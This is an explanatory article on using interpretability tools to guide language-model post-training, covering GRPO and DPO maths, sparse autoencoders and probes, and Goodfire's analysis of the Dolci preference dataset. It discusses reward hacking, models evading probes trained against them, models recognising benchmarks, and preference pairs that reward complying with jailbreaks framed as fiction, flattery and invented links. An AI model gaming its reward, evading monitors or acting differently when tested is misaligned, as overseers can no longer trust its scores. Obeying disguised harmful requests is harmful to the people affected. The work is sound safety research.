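# Using interpretability tools to guide the post-training of language models

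## Post-training, reinforcement learning and the tools that look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it to predict enormous quantities of text, which is called pre-training. Post-training is all later training, meant to shape the model's behaviour or fit it to tasks. The term came out of OpenAI and became prominent with the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December lecture by Nathan Lambert, executive director of Trillium Labs (Lambert, 2026). Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its output. Developers can use its tools to learn things about post-training that the scores reported during training don't show.

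Suppose a team wants a model to fix bugs in software. It collects a few thousand broken programs with tests, lets the model try to fix them, and rewards the attempts that pass. Over a week, the average reward climbs from 0.3 to 0.6. The model may have become better at finding bugs, or merely more consistent at fixing bugs it could already fix half the time. It may also have found a way to pass the tests without fixing anything, which developers call reward hacking. All of these produce the same rising curve, and the curve gives little help in deciding whether to pay for another week of training or collect different programs.

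Side effects are even harder to see. The research institute Ai2 (2026) warns that training may improve a model overall but weaken a safeguard in a particular context, or strengthen a behaviour that no one thought to test for. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), traces the difficulty to the reward, a single number that has to represent many goals at once, so developers see little of what their data teaches. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes the usual practice as guess-and-check: train, evaluate, change something that might help, and train again. Goodfire sells an alternative, so it has reason to portray current practice unfavourably, but it is right that a team can read a fixed set of examples before training, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates most of the data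 as it goes.

### Three methods of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. The team supplies a response for each prompt, and training raises the probability of each token in that response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This works when a person or a stronger model can write a good answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It shortened an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard example of that procedure is OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose developers fine-tuned a model on human demonstrations, trained a separate reward model on human comparisons, and then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model. DPO trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate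 reward model or reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the attempt and gives the reward. Researchers call the model the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and call one complete attempt a rollout. A rollout in mathematics might be several pages of reasoning with an answer at the end. In software work, it can include hundreds of commands and their results.

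Developers combine these methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with SFT on reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning, then SFT on the best of the model's own outputs, then a final round of reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers, including Xiaomi and DeepSeek, had moved to training multiple specialist models and using all of them to teach a single student model. An unwanted habit in the finished model can therefore have come from any of several stages.

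### One step of GRPO

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model. An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each rollout with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network. It scores each rollout against the others on the same problem (*Tricks or Traps?*, 2025).

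A step begins when the policy produces a group of rollouts on one problem. A verifier then scores them. In the binary version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses, a rollout earns 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if it is not. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than its group:

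advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For example, eight rollouts on an algebra problem might earn rewards of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct rollout is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

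Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the result also depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. A program that divides the sum of squares by seven instead of eight gets a standard deviation of 0.463, and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

For rewards of 0 and 1 the advantages depend only on q, the fraction of the group that is correct, which is how *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) treats them. A correct rollout gets √((1−q)/q) and a wrong one gets −√(q/(1−q)). For groups of eight this gives:

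| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success on a hard problem thus pushes the policy strongly, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. If every rollout in a group fails, or every rollout succeeds, all the advantages are zero. Such a zero-variance group uses the compute for eight rollouts but provides no information about which was better.

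In the last step, GRPO updates the policy by raising the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative one. To keep each update small, it computes the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy produced the rollout, and it stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a narrow band. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, a correct rollout stops raising a token's probability once the token has become 20% more likely.

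GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout sets up the equations correctly but makes a mistake on the last line, GRPO lowers the probability of the correct set-up along with the mistake. It also reinforces three useless paragraphs in a rollout that reaches the right answer. Much of this averages out over many rollouts, but the policy still learns a habit that happens to appear more often with success than with failure.

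The average reward in a run like this is the share of single attempts that succeed. Developers also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. They estimate it from a larger pool of attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is about 65%.

### What the reward does to the policy

A policy that pursues reward without restraint can drift a long way from the model that the team started with, and lose abilities that the reward does not measure. The standard remedy is a penalty for drifting. With π₀ for the starting policy, π for the policy in training, x for a prompt, y for a response and r for the reward, the aim is to maximise

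E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

This problem has an exact solution, which Bhalla and colleagues make the basis of their method:

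π′(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π′, multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π′, the objective is β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π′). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never below zero and equals zero when π equals π′, so the objective is highest there.

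A team can use the formula to predict the effect of a small accidental reward. Suppose 10% of a model's responses flatter the user, and flattery earns 1 extra point because the raters liked it, all else being equal. With β at 0.5, the multiplier for a flattering response is exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. The flattering responses then have a weight of 0.10 × 7.39 = 0.739, and the others have a weight of 0.90. Flattery's new share is 0.739/(0.739 + 0.90), or about 45%. The share would be 23% at β = 1 and about 86% at β = 0.25.

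The starting share matters just as much. At β = 0.5, a trait that appears in one response out of ten thousand would rise only to about seven in ten thousand. Bhalla and colleagues make the stronger claim that if a model hardly ever shows a trait after SFT, later post-training almost certainly cannot teach it without damaging other abilities.

DPO is derived by solving the same formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β · log(π′(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x). The Z(x) term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference depends only on how much each response's probability has changed from its starting value. DPO adjusts the policy until those changes account for the preferences, without needing to compute a reward.

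Bhalla and colleagues also use the solution to split the reward into parts. If a reward mixes several statistically independent concepts, such as helpfulness, honesty and length, the logarithm of the final policy equals the logarithm of the starting policy plus one term for each concept. Some terms are unintended and arise because raters happened to prefer, for example, longer answers or answers with more headings. Training does not distinguish these from the intended terms. Independence is a strong assumption, since longer answers are often more helpful, and where it fails the sum is only a rough approximation.

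The formula describes the end point of a perfect optimisation, and real runs stop before it. Some also leave out the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trained models to do mathematics with tools, dropped it to encourage exploration. Without the penalty (β = 0), the optimal policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Only the small size and limited number of training steps, and the starting model's tendencies, keep the trained policy from reaching that point. The 45% in the example is therefore best taken as a rough guide to direction and size.

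### Activations, features, probes and steering

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model on which Bhalla and colleagues tested their methods, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space and look for directions in that space that carry meaning. A feature is a direction that tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as French text or an apology.

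A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without anyone naming them in advance. It is a small separate network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a much longer list f = ReLU(W·h + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder approximates h as a sum of fixed directions, each weighted by the corresponding entry of f. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that grows with the size of the entries in f. This penalty makes f sparse, so perhaps a few dozen of many thousands of features are active on any one token. A person or a language model then reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label for it.

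Goodfire shows how such a dictionary can break up a training signal. It took a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. For each SAE feature, it measured how far a training step on that text would push the activations along the feature's direction, weighted the result by how active the feature was, and averaged over the text. Features for mathematics and pirate speech both rose, as expected. So did features that Goodfire had labelled "transitional phrases beginning with So" and "encouraging and positive language". These last two were unrelated to the purpose of the exercise, and a reward curve would have missed them because it would have shown only the better arithmetic.

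SAEs have several limits. They reconstruct activations imperfectly, so part of every activation falls outside the features. A feature's label is based on the passages where the feature is strongest and can be wrong about the rest. A feature that becomes more active after training is correlated with the new behaviour but may not cause it. Goodfire adds that networks seem to store some information along curved surfaces, which a set of straight directions captures badly, and that the meaning of a model's parts drifts during training. An SAE fitted to one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) may therefore misdescribe a later one.

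A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether some property is present. Researchers record the activations on examples with and without the property, such as true and false claims, and fit the classifier to them, usually as a weighted sum converted into a probability. Probes take little enough compute to run on every rollout, and Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes some that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the property in the examples, such as length or tone. If teams train the model directly against a probe, the model may learn to evade the probe while the behaviour stays. Goodfire concedes that this happens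 in naive versions, though it reports that fairly simple modifications have held up.

The difference-in-means direction is even simpler. Researchers average the activations over responses that show a trait, average them over responses that do not, and subtract the second average from the first. Projecting a new activation onto this direction gives a score for the trait. The method needs few examples and almost no computation, but the direction will also pick up any other consistent difference between the two sets of responses. If the cheerful responses are also shorter than the others, for example, the direction will mix cheerfulness with brevity.

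Researchers can also use the same direction for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model generates text. If adding a "formality" direction makes the text more formal and subtracting it makes the text less formal, the direction has a causal effect on the output. This is stronger evidence than a probe or a feature label can provide. However, it doesn't show whether the model normally uses that direction to produce formal text, and a large enough push in almost any direction will degrade the writing.

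Bhalla and colleagues point out that the activation of an SAE feature, the projection onto a steering vector and the raw output of a probe can all serve as estimates of the log-odds that a response expresses a concept. In the formula for the best policy, extra reward for a concept simply adds to its log-odds. In the flattery example, the odds rose from 1:9 to about 0.82:1, an increase of exactly 2 in log-odds, which is the extra reward divided by β. So a tool that estimates a concept's log-odds measures, in principle, the quantity that the reward shifts. In practice, somebody has to check the calibration, because an SAE activation of 3 does not necessarily correspond to log-odds of 3.

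Other tools use language models to read large numbers of rollouts and look for changes in behaviour. They don't examine activations, so they work even when a team has no access to a model's internals.

### The cost of a training run

This would matter less if post-training took little compute, because a team could then try every variant and keep the best. It used to take fairly little. DeepSeek used about 2.66 million GPU-hours to pre-train R1 and 0.14 million, about 5% as many, for its reinforcement learning. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs these models.) According to Lambert's December 2026 account, reinforcement learning on balance now uses more compute than pre-training.

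His main example is Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters whose weights the American company Reflection AI released on 16 October 2026. Reflection says the model finishes a task in far fewer tokens than others of its size (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). The company pre-trained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 of them for four weeks, producing more than 100 million rollouts. Lambert calculates that pre-training took under 4.1 million GPU-hours and reinforcement learning about 7.1 million, more than 1.7 times as many. For Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, he estimates a ratio of about four, but cautions that the company did not publish the number of processors it used in pre-training.

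GPU-hours somewhat overstate the shift. In reinforcement learning, GPUs spend much of their time generating rollouts, which uses them less efficiently, so reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of the hours. Estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert reproduces, still show a similar shift across whole companies. Pre-training's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to a projected 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to a projected 55%.

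Long tasks account for much of the expense. In a November talk at Cornell University, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) shows figures from Microsoft AI for a million rollouts in one day of a production run. The median rollout took 2 minutes for following instructions, 7 minutes for mathematics and science, and 93 minutes, over 249 turns, for software engineering. When no program can check the answer, a language model has to grade it, which adds to the expense. At this scale nobody reads the training data. Reading Beam's 100 million rollouts at one minute each, without stopping, would take one person about 190 years.

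Developers have started to bring in outsiders to help inspect their models. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors in its announcement of 16 November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to a passage of the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs, chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish findings as they go.

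### The decisions a team has to make

Before and during a run, a team has to settle several matters on which a reward curve gives little guidance:

- Which data to use. Preference pairs may carry lessons that no one intended, and a problem that the model always solves or never solves yields only zero-variance groups.
- In what order to present it. A problem that is hopeless in the first week may be useful in the third, once the policy succeeds on it now and then.
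- How many rollouts to give each problem. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance, at four times the cost.
- What to reward, and how strongly to hold the policy to its starting point. In the flattery example a change in β from 1 to 0.25 took the trait from 23% of responses to 86%.
- When to stop. A flat curve may mean that the policy has learned what the problems can teach, or that most groups have become zero-variance while harder problems would still help. A rising curve may mean only that the policy is getting better at pleasing the verifier.

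## Predicting what preference data will teach before training

A preference dataset contains a chosen and a rejected response to each prompt. The whole dataset exists before DPO starts, but reading every pair is impractical. Dolci, the open dataset that Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models, has 259,922 preference pairs. Reading them at two minutes each, without stopping, would take one person about a year.

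On 11 June 2026, Goodfire published predictive data debugging, a method for searching a preference dataset using the activations of the model about to be trained on it. The method relies on the fact that DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, intended or not. If the chosen responses contain more links, training should make the model produce more links.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that if a team instead trains the model and runs its usual tests, it cannot tell from a worse score which of 260,000 pairs caused it. Inspecting the data before training requires one pass of every pair through the model. This takes roughly a quarter of the arithmetic of one epoch of DPO, which also computes gradients and runs the text through a frozen copy of the starting model. Inspection also requires an SAE for that model, which can be reused for many datasets.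 Bhalla and colleagues trained theirs on 750 million tokens.

### From pairs to feature clusters

Bhalla and colleagues used a Llama-3.1-8B model that they had fine-tuned on Dolci's SFT examples. They ran each prompt and both its responses through this model and converted the activations into about 65,000 SAE features. They place the SAE on layer 24 of the model's 32 in the main text but on layer 20 in an appendix. For each piece of text, they recorded every feature's highest activation and its firing rate, the share of tokens on which it was active.

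Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour. An SAE may have one feature for bold text in Markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX. The researchers therefore grouped features into clusters and had GPT-5-mini write labels from examples. The labels help people navigate the results but are not used in the statistics.

The researchers then followed two procedures. In the prompt view, they started with a kind of prompt and looked for what the preferences reward in responses to it. In the feature view, they started with something responses do and looked for the parts of the dataset that reward or penalise it.

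### The prompt view

The prompt view has four steps:

1. Cluster the features that tend to be active on the same prompts. One cluster might contain features for fiction, role-play and crime.
2. For each feature, subtract its activation on the rejected response from its activation on the chosen response. Cluster the features whose differences rise and fall together across the dataset. One of these clusters might cover apologies and refusals.
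3. Give every pair a prompt score, which is the average activity of a prompt cluster's features, and a response score, which is the average chosen-minus-rejected difference over a response cluster's features. Before averaging, standardise each difference by subtracting the feature's mean difference in the whole dataset and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Take the pairs with the highest prompt scores and compare their mean response score with the mean for all other pairs.

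In 100 of the 1,000 pairs in an invented dataset, the user asks for dangerous instructions as part of a story. In one of these pairs, the chosen response is a story that includes the instructions, and the rejected response is a refusal. An "apology" feature reaches 0 on the chosen response and 6 on the rejected one, a difference of −6. This feature's differences have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so the standardised difference is (−6 + 0.5)/2.5 = −2.2. A "suggests a safer alternative" feature has a difference of −3, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, which gives −1.5. If the refusal cluster contains only these two features, the pair's response score is the average of −2.2 and −1.5, or −1.85.

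Suppose the 100 story pairs score −1.20 on average. Standardised scores average zero over the whole dataset, so the other 900 pairs must average +0.13. The difference between the story pairs and the rest is therefore −1.33. The hypothesis is then that DPO will make the model refuse less often when a dangerous request is presented as fiction.

A count over the whole dataset could miss this. Bhalla and colleagues point out that chosen responses could contain more refusals overall because they refuse dangerous requests, which the team presumably wants, or because they refuse ordinary requests for advice, which it doesn't.

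### The feature view

For the feature view, the researchers grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 clusters. They then sorted the preference pairs into 512 groups by what the responses are about. They added together each feature's firing rates on the chosen and rejected responses, so the sorting doesn't depend on which response won. They set aside about 13,000 pairs with too little feature activity to sort. The median group has 401 pairs.

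Grouping pairs by the sum avoids a circular argument. If the researchers had grouped them by the difference between chosen and rejected responses, every group would show a difference by construction. With the sum, a pair whose chosen response refuses to describe violence can land in the same group as a pair whose rejected response refuses, so the researchers can meaningfully compare how common each is.

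The chosen-minus-rejected score here is a simple count. A feature contributes +1 if its firing rate is above 1% on the chosen response only, −1 if it is above 1% on the rejected response only, and 0 otherwise. The score for the pair is the average over the cluster's features. The invented story pair might look like this:

| Feature in the refusal cluster | Firing rate, chosen | Firing rate, rejected | Contribution |
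|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0% | 8% | −1 |
| Statement of inability | 0% | 12% | −1 |
| Safer alternative | 0.5% | 5% | −1 |
| Legal warning | 3% | 4% | 0 |

The score is −3/4 = −0.75. Suppose the 100 story pairs average −0.40 and the other 900 average +0.05. The effect is the difference, −0.40 − 0.05 = −0.45. Chosen responses are often longer, which gives every feature more chances to appear, so comparing the story pairs' average with zero would be misleading. Subtracting the other pairs' average removes a bias shared by the whole dataset.

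The researchers also compare the gap with the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation is 0.5 both inside and outside, the gap is 0.9 standard deviations, and 0.8 counts as large in Goodfire's guide to its data viewer. The Welch statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, √(0.25/100 + 0.25/900) = 0.053, which gives −8.5. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance if the pairs were independent.

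The rows often aren't independent, because datasets reuse topics and templates. The split-half check partly guards against this. The researchers recalculate the gap separately on the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows, and keep a result only if both gaps have the same sign. For example, they would keep the story group if its gaps were −0.48 and −0.42. They would drop a gardening group with an overall gap of +0.10 if its two gaps were +0.25 and −0.05. By default, the viewer ranks the remaining results by the smaller of the two gaps in absolute value, which is 0.42 for the story group.

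The 814 feature clusters and 512 groups form more than 400,000 combinations, and a pure-noise result has about an even chance of showing the same sign in both halves, so the ranking filters out more of these results than the sign test does. Neither can remove a problem that both halves share, such as hundreds of prompts from one template. Bhalla and colleagues describe the split-half check only for the feature view, but a team could as easily repeat the prompt view's comparison on each half.

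### How well the predictions matched

To test the predictions, the researchers trained the Llama model on Dolci with DPO. They sampled the model's responses to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much the activity of each feature cluster had changed. They then compared these changes with the ones they had predicted from the data alone. For the feature view, R² was 0.9, meaning that a linear fit to the predictions explains 90% of the variation in the measured changes. For the prompt view, R² was 0.58.

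The 0.9 is a strong result for a method that uses only the data and the starting model. It applies to feature clusters that appear throughout the dataset, such as formatting, stock refusals and the tone of a helpful assistant. It was measured on prompts from the training dataset, so it doesn't show how well the predictions hold for unfamiliar requests. The prediction and the measurement also came from the same SAE, so a cluster labelled "politeness" that actually responded to long sentences would still count as a success if its activity changed as predicted.

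The prompt view makes more specific predictions, each about one concept in response to one kind of prompt. Many of its prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs in Dolci. With a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 260 pairs has a standard error of 0.03, ten times that of an average over 26,000. These clusters also have a weak effect on the model. At 128 pairs per update, the batch size in some of the paper's other experiments, one epoch takes about 2,000 updates, and a pair from a cluster of this size appears about once every eight updates. The other 99.9% of the data also changes how the model responds to those prompts. A team can therefore read the dataset correctly and still see little change, or see a change caused by other data.

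Goodfire also cites a test in which the researchers deliberately added a trait. They rewrote about 5% of the training data so that responses included the word "goblin", and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its responses. Goodfire reports that its pipeline identified the problem. However, the paper presents this experiment as a test of ways to remove a trait, using a goblin direction that the researchers built from examples written for it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the clustering would reveal a trait nobody was looking for, especially one fifty times rarer.

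### Compliance with harmful requests

The most consequential finding in Dolci was a set of preference pairs that reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Many of the prompts disguise the request as fiction. One casts the model as a rogue AI in a lawless world called Cyberia and asks it to find a dealer for a certain substance. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected one refuses.

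Bhalla and colleagues then measured refusals before and after DPO on four models. The safety score in the table is the average over five benchmarks, most of which consist of harmful requests, often with tricks to get around a refusal. The accuracy figure is the average over 17 reasoning tasks.

| Model | Safety score (higher is safer) | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
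| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.849 → 0.758 | 15.7% → 21.7% | 88.8% → 98.8% | 40.4% → 43.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.874 → 0.830 | 12.0% → 13.2% | 89.6% → 98.0% | 54.1% → 62.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.904 → 0.815 | 9.0% → 14.3% | 90.0% → 100% | 58.8% → 69.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.911 → 0.775 | 7.4% → 19.7% | 88.4% → 97.6% | 50.7% → 62.3% |

All four models became more accurate and more willing to answer harmless requests, but they also became less safe. DPO seems to have taught them to comply more in general, including with dangerous requests. A team that looked only at accuracy and needless refusals would have concluded that training had gone well.

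The Tulu model was trained on a different preference dataset, so its result shows that the problem is not limited to Dolci, but does not test a prediction made from Dolci. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) also used SAEs to describe what separates preferred from rejected responses, and found a similar pattern in votes by the public. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, which improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

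There is some causal evidence, beyond the correlation, that the pairs are responsible for the behaviour. Dropping the 5% of pairs that most strongly favoured compliance over refusal kept Llama's rate of harmful responses at 15.6% after DPO. In its September account of the work on Olmo, Ai2 says that Goodfire traced part of the regression to examples in Dolci, so other causes may have contributed.

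Ai2 says the tracing was possible because its models are open. It publishes the individual preference pairs, checkpoints from before and after DPO, the training recipes and the evaluation suite. Leon Bergen, one of the paper's lead researchers, told Ai2 that this let the team change one component and measure the effect against the official Olmo checkpoints, without guessing which stage was responsible. Ai2 has an interest in promoting open models, but it is right that outsiders need these materials. With only the finished weights, they could discover that a model complies too readily, but could not look up the pairs that taught it to. The model's developer has all these materials and can run the inspection in private.

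### Invented links, flattery and fish

Bhalla and colleagues used the prompt view to find several narrower behaviours. For each one, they wrote 100 test prompts and compared the Llama model before and after DPO.

One cluster contains requests for resources on sensitive subjects, such as the stigma of unemployment. The chosen responses offer web links and the rejected ones mostly do not. After DPO, the number of links that failed to open across the 100 responses rose from 37 to 412. A link can fail because the site blocks automated requests, but the researchers also checked by hand and found that the links were almost always made up. The features could reveal that the data rewards links, but a person had to check whether the links were real.

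Another cluster contains confused or grandiose questions about physics. In one pair, a user complains that no one can explain what a photon is. The chosen response opens by calling the user's concern "profoundly valid", while the rejected response simply defines a photon. The researchers tested the model with nonsense equations and had GPT-5.5 rate how much each response praised the user's question, from 1 to 7. The average rose from 1.32 to 2.18 after training. Because the rating measures praise, the increase is better evidence of flattery than of agreement with bad physics. However, in one published example, the trained model adopts a speculative premise it should have corrected.

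General tests of sycophancy had shown almost no change, although Goodfire had expected an increase. The starting model already scored high on those tests, and the researchers found few clearly sycophantic examples in the preference data outside the physics cluster. The general tests alone would therefore not have revealed that sycophancy increased in the one area of physics.

A third kind of prompt asks the model to choose a dataset for a research idea. The chosen responses explain what the dataset contains and the rejected ones just name it. After DPO, the model could name a benchmark from a description of it 25% of the time, up from 8%. A model that recognises its tests may behave differently on them, which would make its scores less reliable.

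The oddest cluster consists of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish with the smell. The chosen responses write the scene in detail, while the rejected ones politely decline. After DPO, the model's average score on seven markers of the genre rose from 3.26 to 3.87. A fixed list of concerns would be unlikely to include this behavior, which is a good reason to search the data without one. The cluster also shows how hard it is to identify which data causes a behavior. When the researchers removed it before DPO, the score was 3.91, slightly higher than with the cluster included. They adapted their method to unpaired data and found a much larger cluster of the same stories in the SFT examples. They attribute the result to DPO strengthening a habit the model already had, perhaps through other pairs that reward creative writing.

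Bhalla and colleagues chose these cases because they were striking. The cases show that the method can find real problems that other tests miss, but not how often a highly ranked cluster is a false alarm.

### Where the method stops

The researchers tested their predictions on one base model, one dataset and one training algorithm. The refusal results cover more models, but they measure the outcome of training, and the researchers report no equivalent R² figures for Olmo or the 70-billion-parameter model. The predictions also give only the direction and relative size of a change in behaviour, not its absolute size, which depends on settings such as β that the calculation does not include.

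The method can detect only differences that the SAE's features capture. Goodfire's guide describes it as a search for differences that the base model's representations already contain. If the model does not distinguish a sound proof from a merely plausible one, no feature will separate them, even if people chose the responses on that basis. The SAE also accounts for only 83% of the variance in activations on Dolci, so the method misses any difference in the other 17%.

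Some effects of training do not show up in a comparison of this kind. Bhalla and colleagues cite experiments in which training on one narrow behaviour also changed behaviours that were absent from the data.

It is also unclear how much the method gains from using the model's own activations. The method measures which concepts separate the responses, but what the model will learn from them is still an inference, though one the R² results support. Goodfire therefore overstates the difference when it argues that its method measures directly what training will teach, while a language model reading the dataset has to guess. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* reports that Movva and colleagues found the bias against refusals with text representations from a separate model. *Probe based data attribution* itself tackles the reverse problem, starting from a change in behaviour after training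 and looking for the data responsible. It compares the direction of the change in the model's activations with a direction for each training example. The researchers then edit the data and retrain to check whether they identified the right examples.

### Why RLVR needs something else

In RLVR, the policy generates its responses during training, so a team has no chosen and rejected responses to analyze beforehand. The team could build a substitute by sampling rollouts from the starting policy and treating passes as chosen and failures as rejected. The same statistics would then give a reasonable forecast of the first few updates, before the policy has changed much. The forecast would miss problems that the policy learns to solve only later and strategies absent from the sample. If the starting policy cheats a verifier once in 10,000 rollouts, a sample of 2,000 has an 18% chance of including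 at least one case. A run of 100 million rollouts, like the one for Beam, would include about 10,000 cases even at that rate, and the rate would rise as training rewarded each success.

Bhalla and colleagues expect their framework to extend to training for reasoning, because the objective has the same mathematical form, but they have not tested this. In June, Goodfire listed RLVR and live views of training runs among its plans. For now, a team that trains with RLVR has to study the policy's checkpoints and rollouts as the run produces them.

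## Comparing checkpoints to see what reinforcement learning changed inside the model

A team can run the same prompts through every checkpoint of a training run and compare the activations. Comparing an SAE trained on the first checkpoint with another trained on the last won't reliably show which features appeared, grew or vanished, because each SAE starts from random values and orders its features arbitrarily. Feature 2,026 might respond to French text in one SAE and to semicolons in the other. The two SAEs may also divide the same activations differently, so that one feature for apologies in the first corresponds to three narrower features in the second. Researchers can try to pair the features up afterwards, but then they can't easily tell a change in the model from a bad match.

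### Four ways to keep features comparable

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single SAE on activations from all the checkpoints and then froze it, so each feature is the same direction at every checkpoint. Because the training data includes later checkpoints, the SAE can also include features that emerge only during the run. However, the team can't train the SAE until the checkpoints exist. And if the model starts to represent a concept along a slightly different direction, the frozen SAE may show one feature fading and another growing, even though the model uses the concept as before.

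A second option is to update the SAE during the run. SAE-Track, a 2025 method, fine-tunes the previous checkpoint's SAE on each new checkpoint, so each feature keeps its number and researchers can follow a run as it happens. Du and colleagues object that the SAE then needs careful training at every checkpoint, and that an inherited set of features is poorly suited to detecting new ones. Updating the SAE also makes changes harder to interpret, because both the model and the SAE change between checkpoints.

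A third option is a crosscoder, which is an SAE that reads two or more models at once. For the same token, its encoder combines the activations h₁ and h₂ of two models into one list of features, f = ReLU(W₁·h₁ + W₂·h₂ + b). A separate decoder for each model then reconstructs that model's activations from the list. Every feature therefore has a direction in each model, and the sizes of these directions show how much each model relies on it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, summarise this with a ratio:

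specificity = size in trained model / (size in starting model + size in trained model)

A feature's size in a model is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in its direction. A feature with a size of 3 in the trained model and 1 in the starting model scores 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the feature has the same size in both models, and a score of 1 means only the trained model has it.

Crosscoders work well for comparing two or three finished models, even if a concept's direction has moved between them. They're less convenient for a long series of checkpoints because feature numbers don't match across separately trained crosscoders, just as they don't across separate SAEs. Training also penalizes the size of a feature's direction in each model, which can shrink a weak contribution to zero and make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

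The last option is to compare individual neurons instead of the learned features. A neuron is one hidden unit in a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of the layer that processes each token separately. For each token, it computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is the same unit at every checkpoint, because training changes the weights but not the layout. Comparing neurons also requires no extra training.

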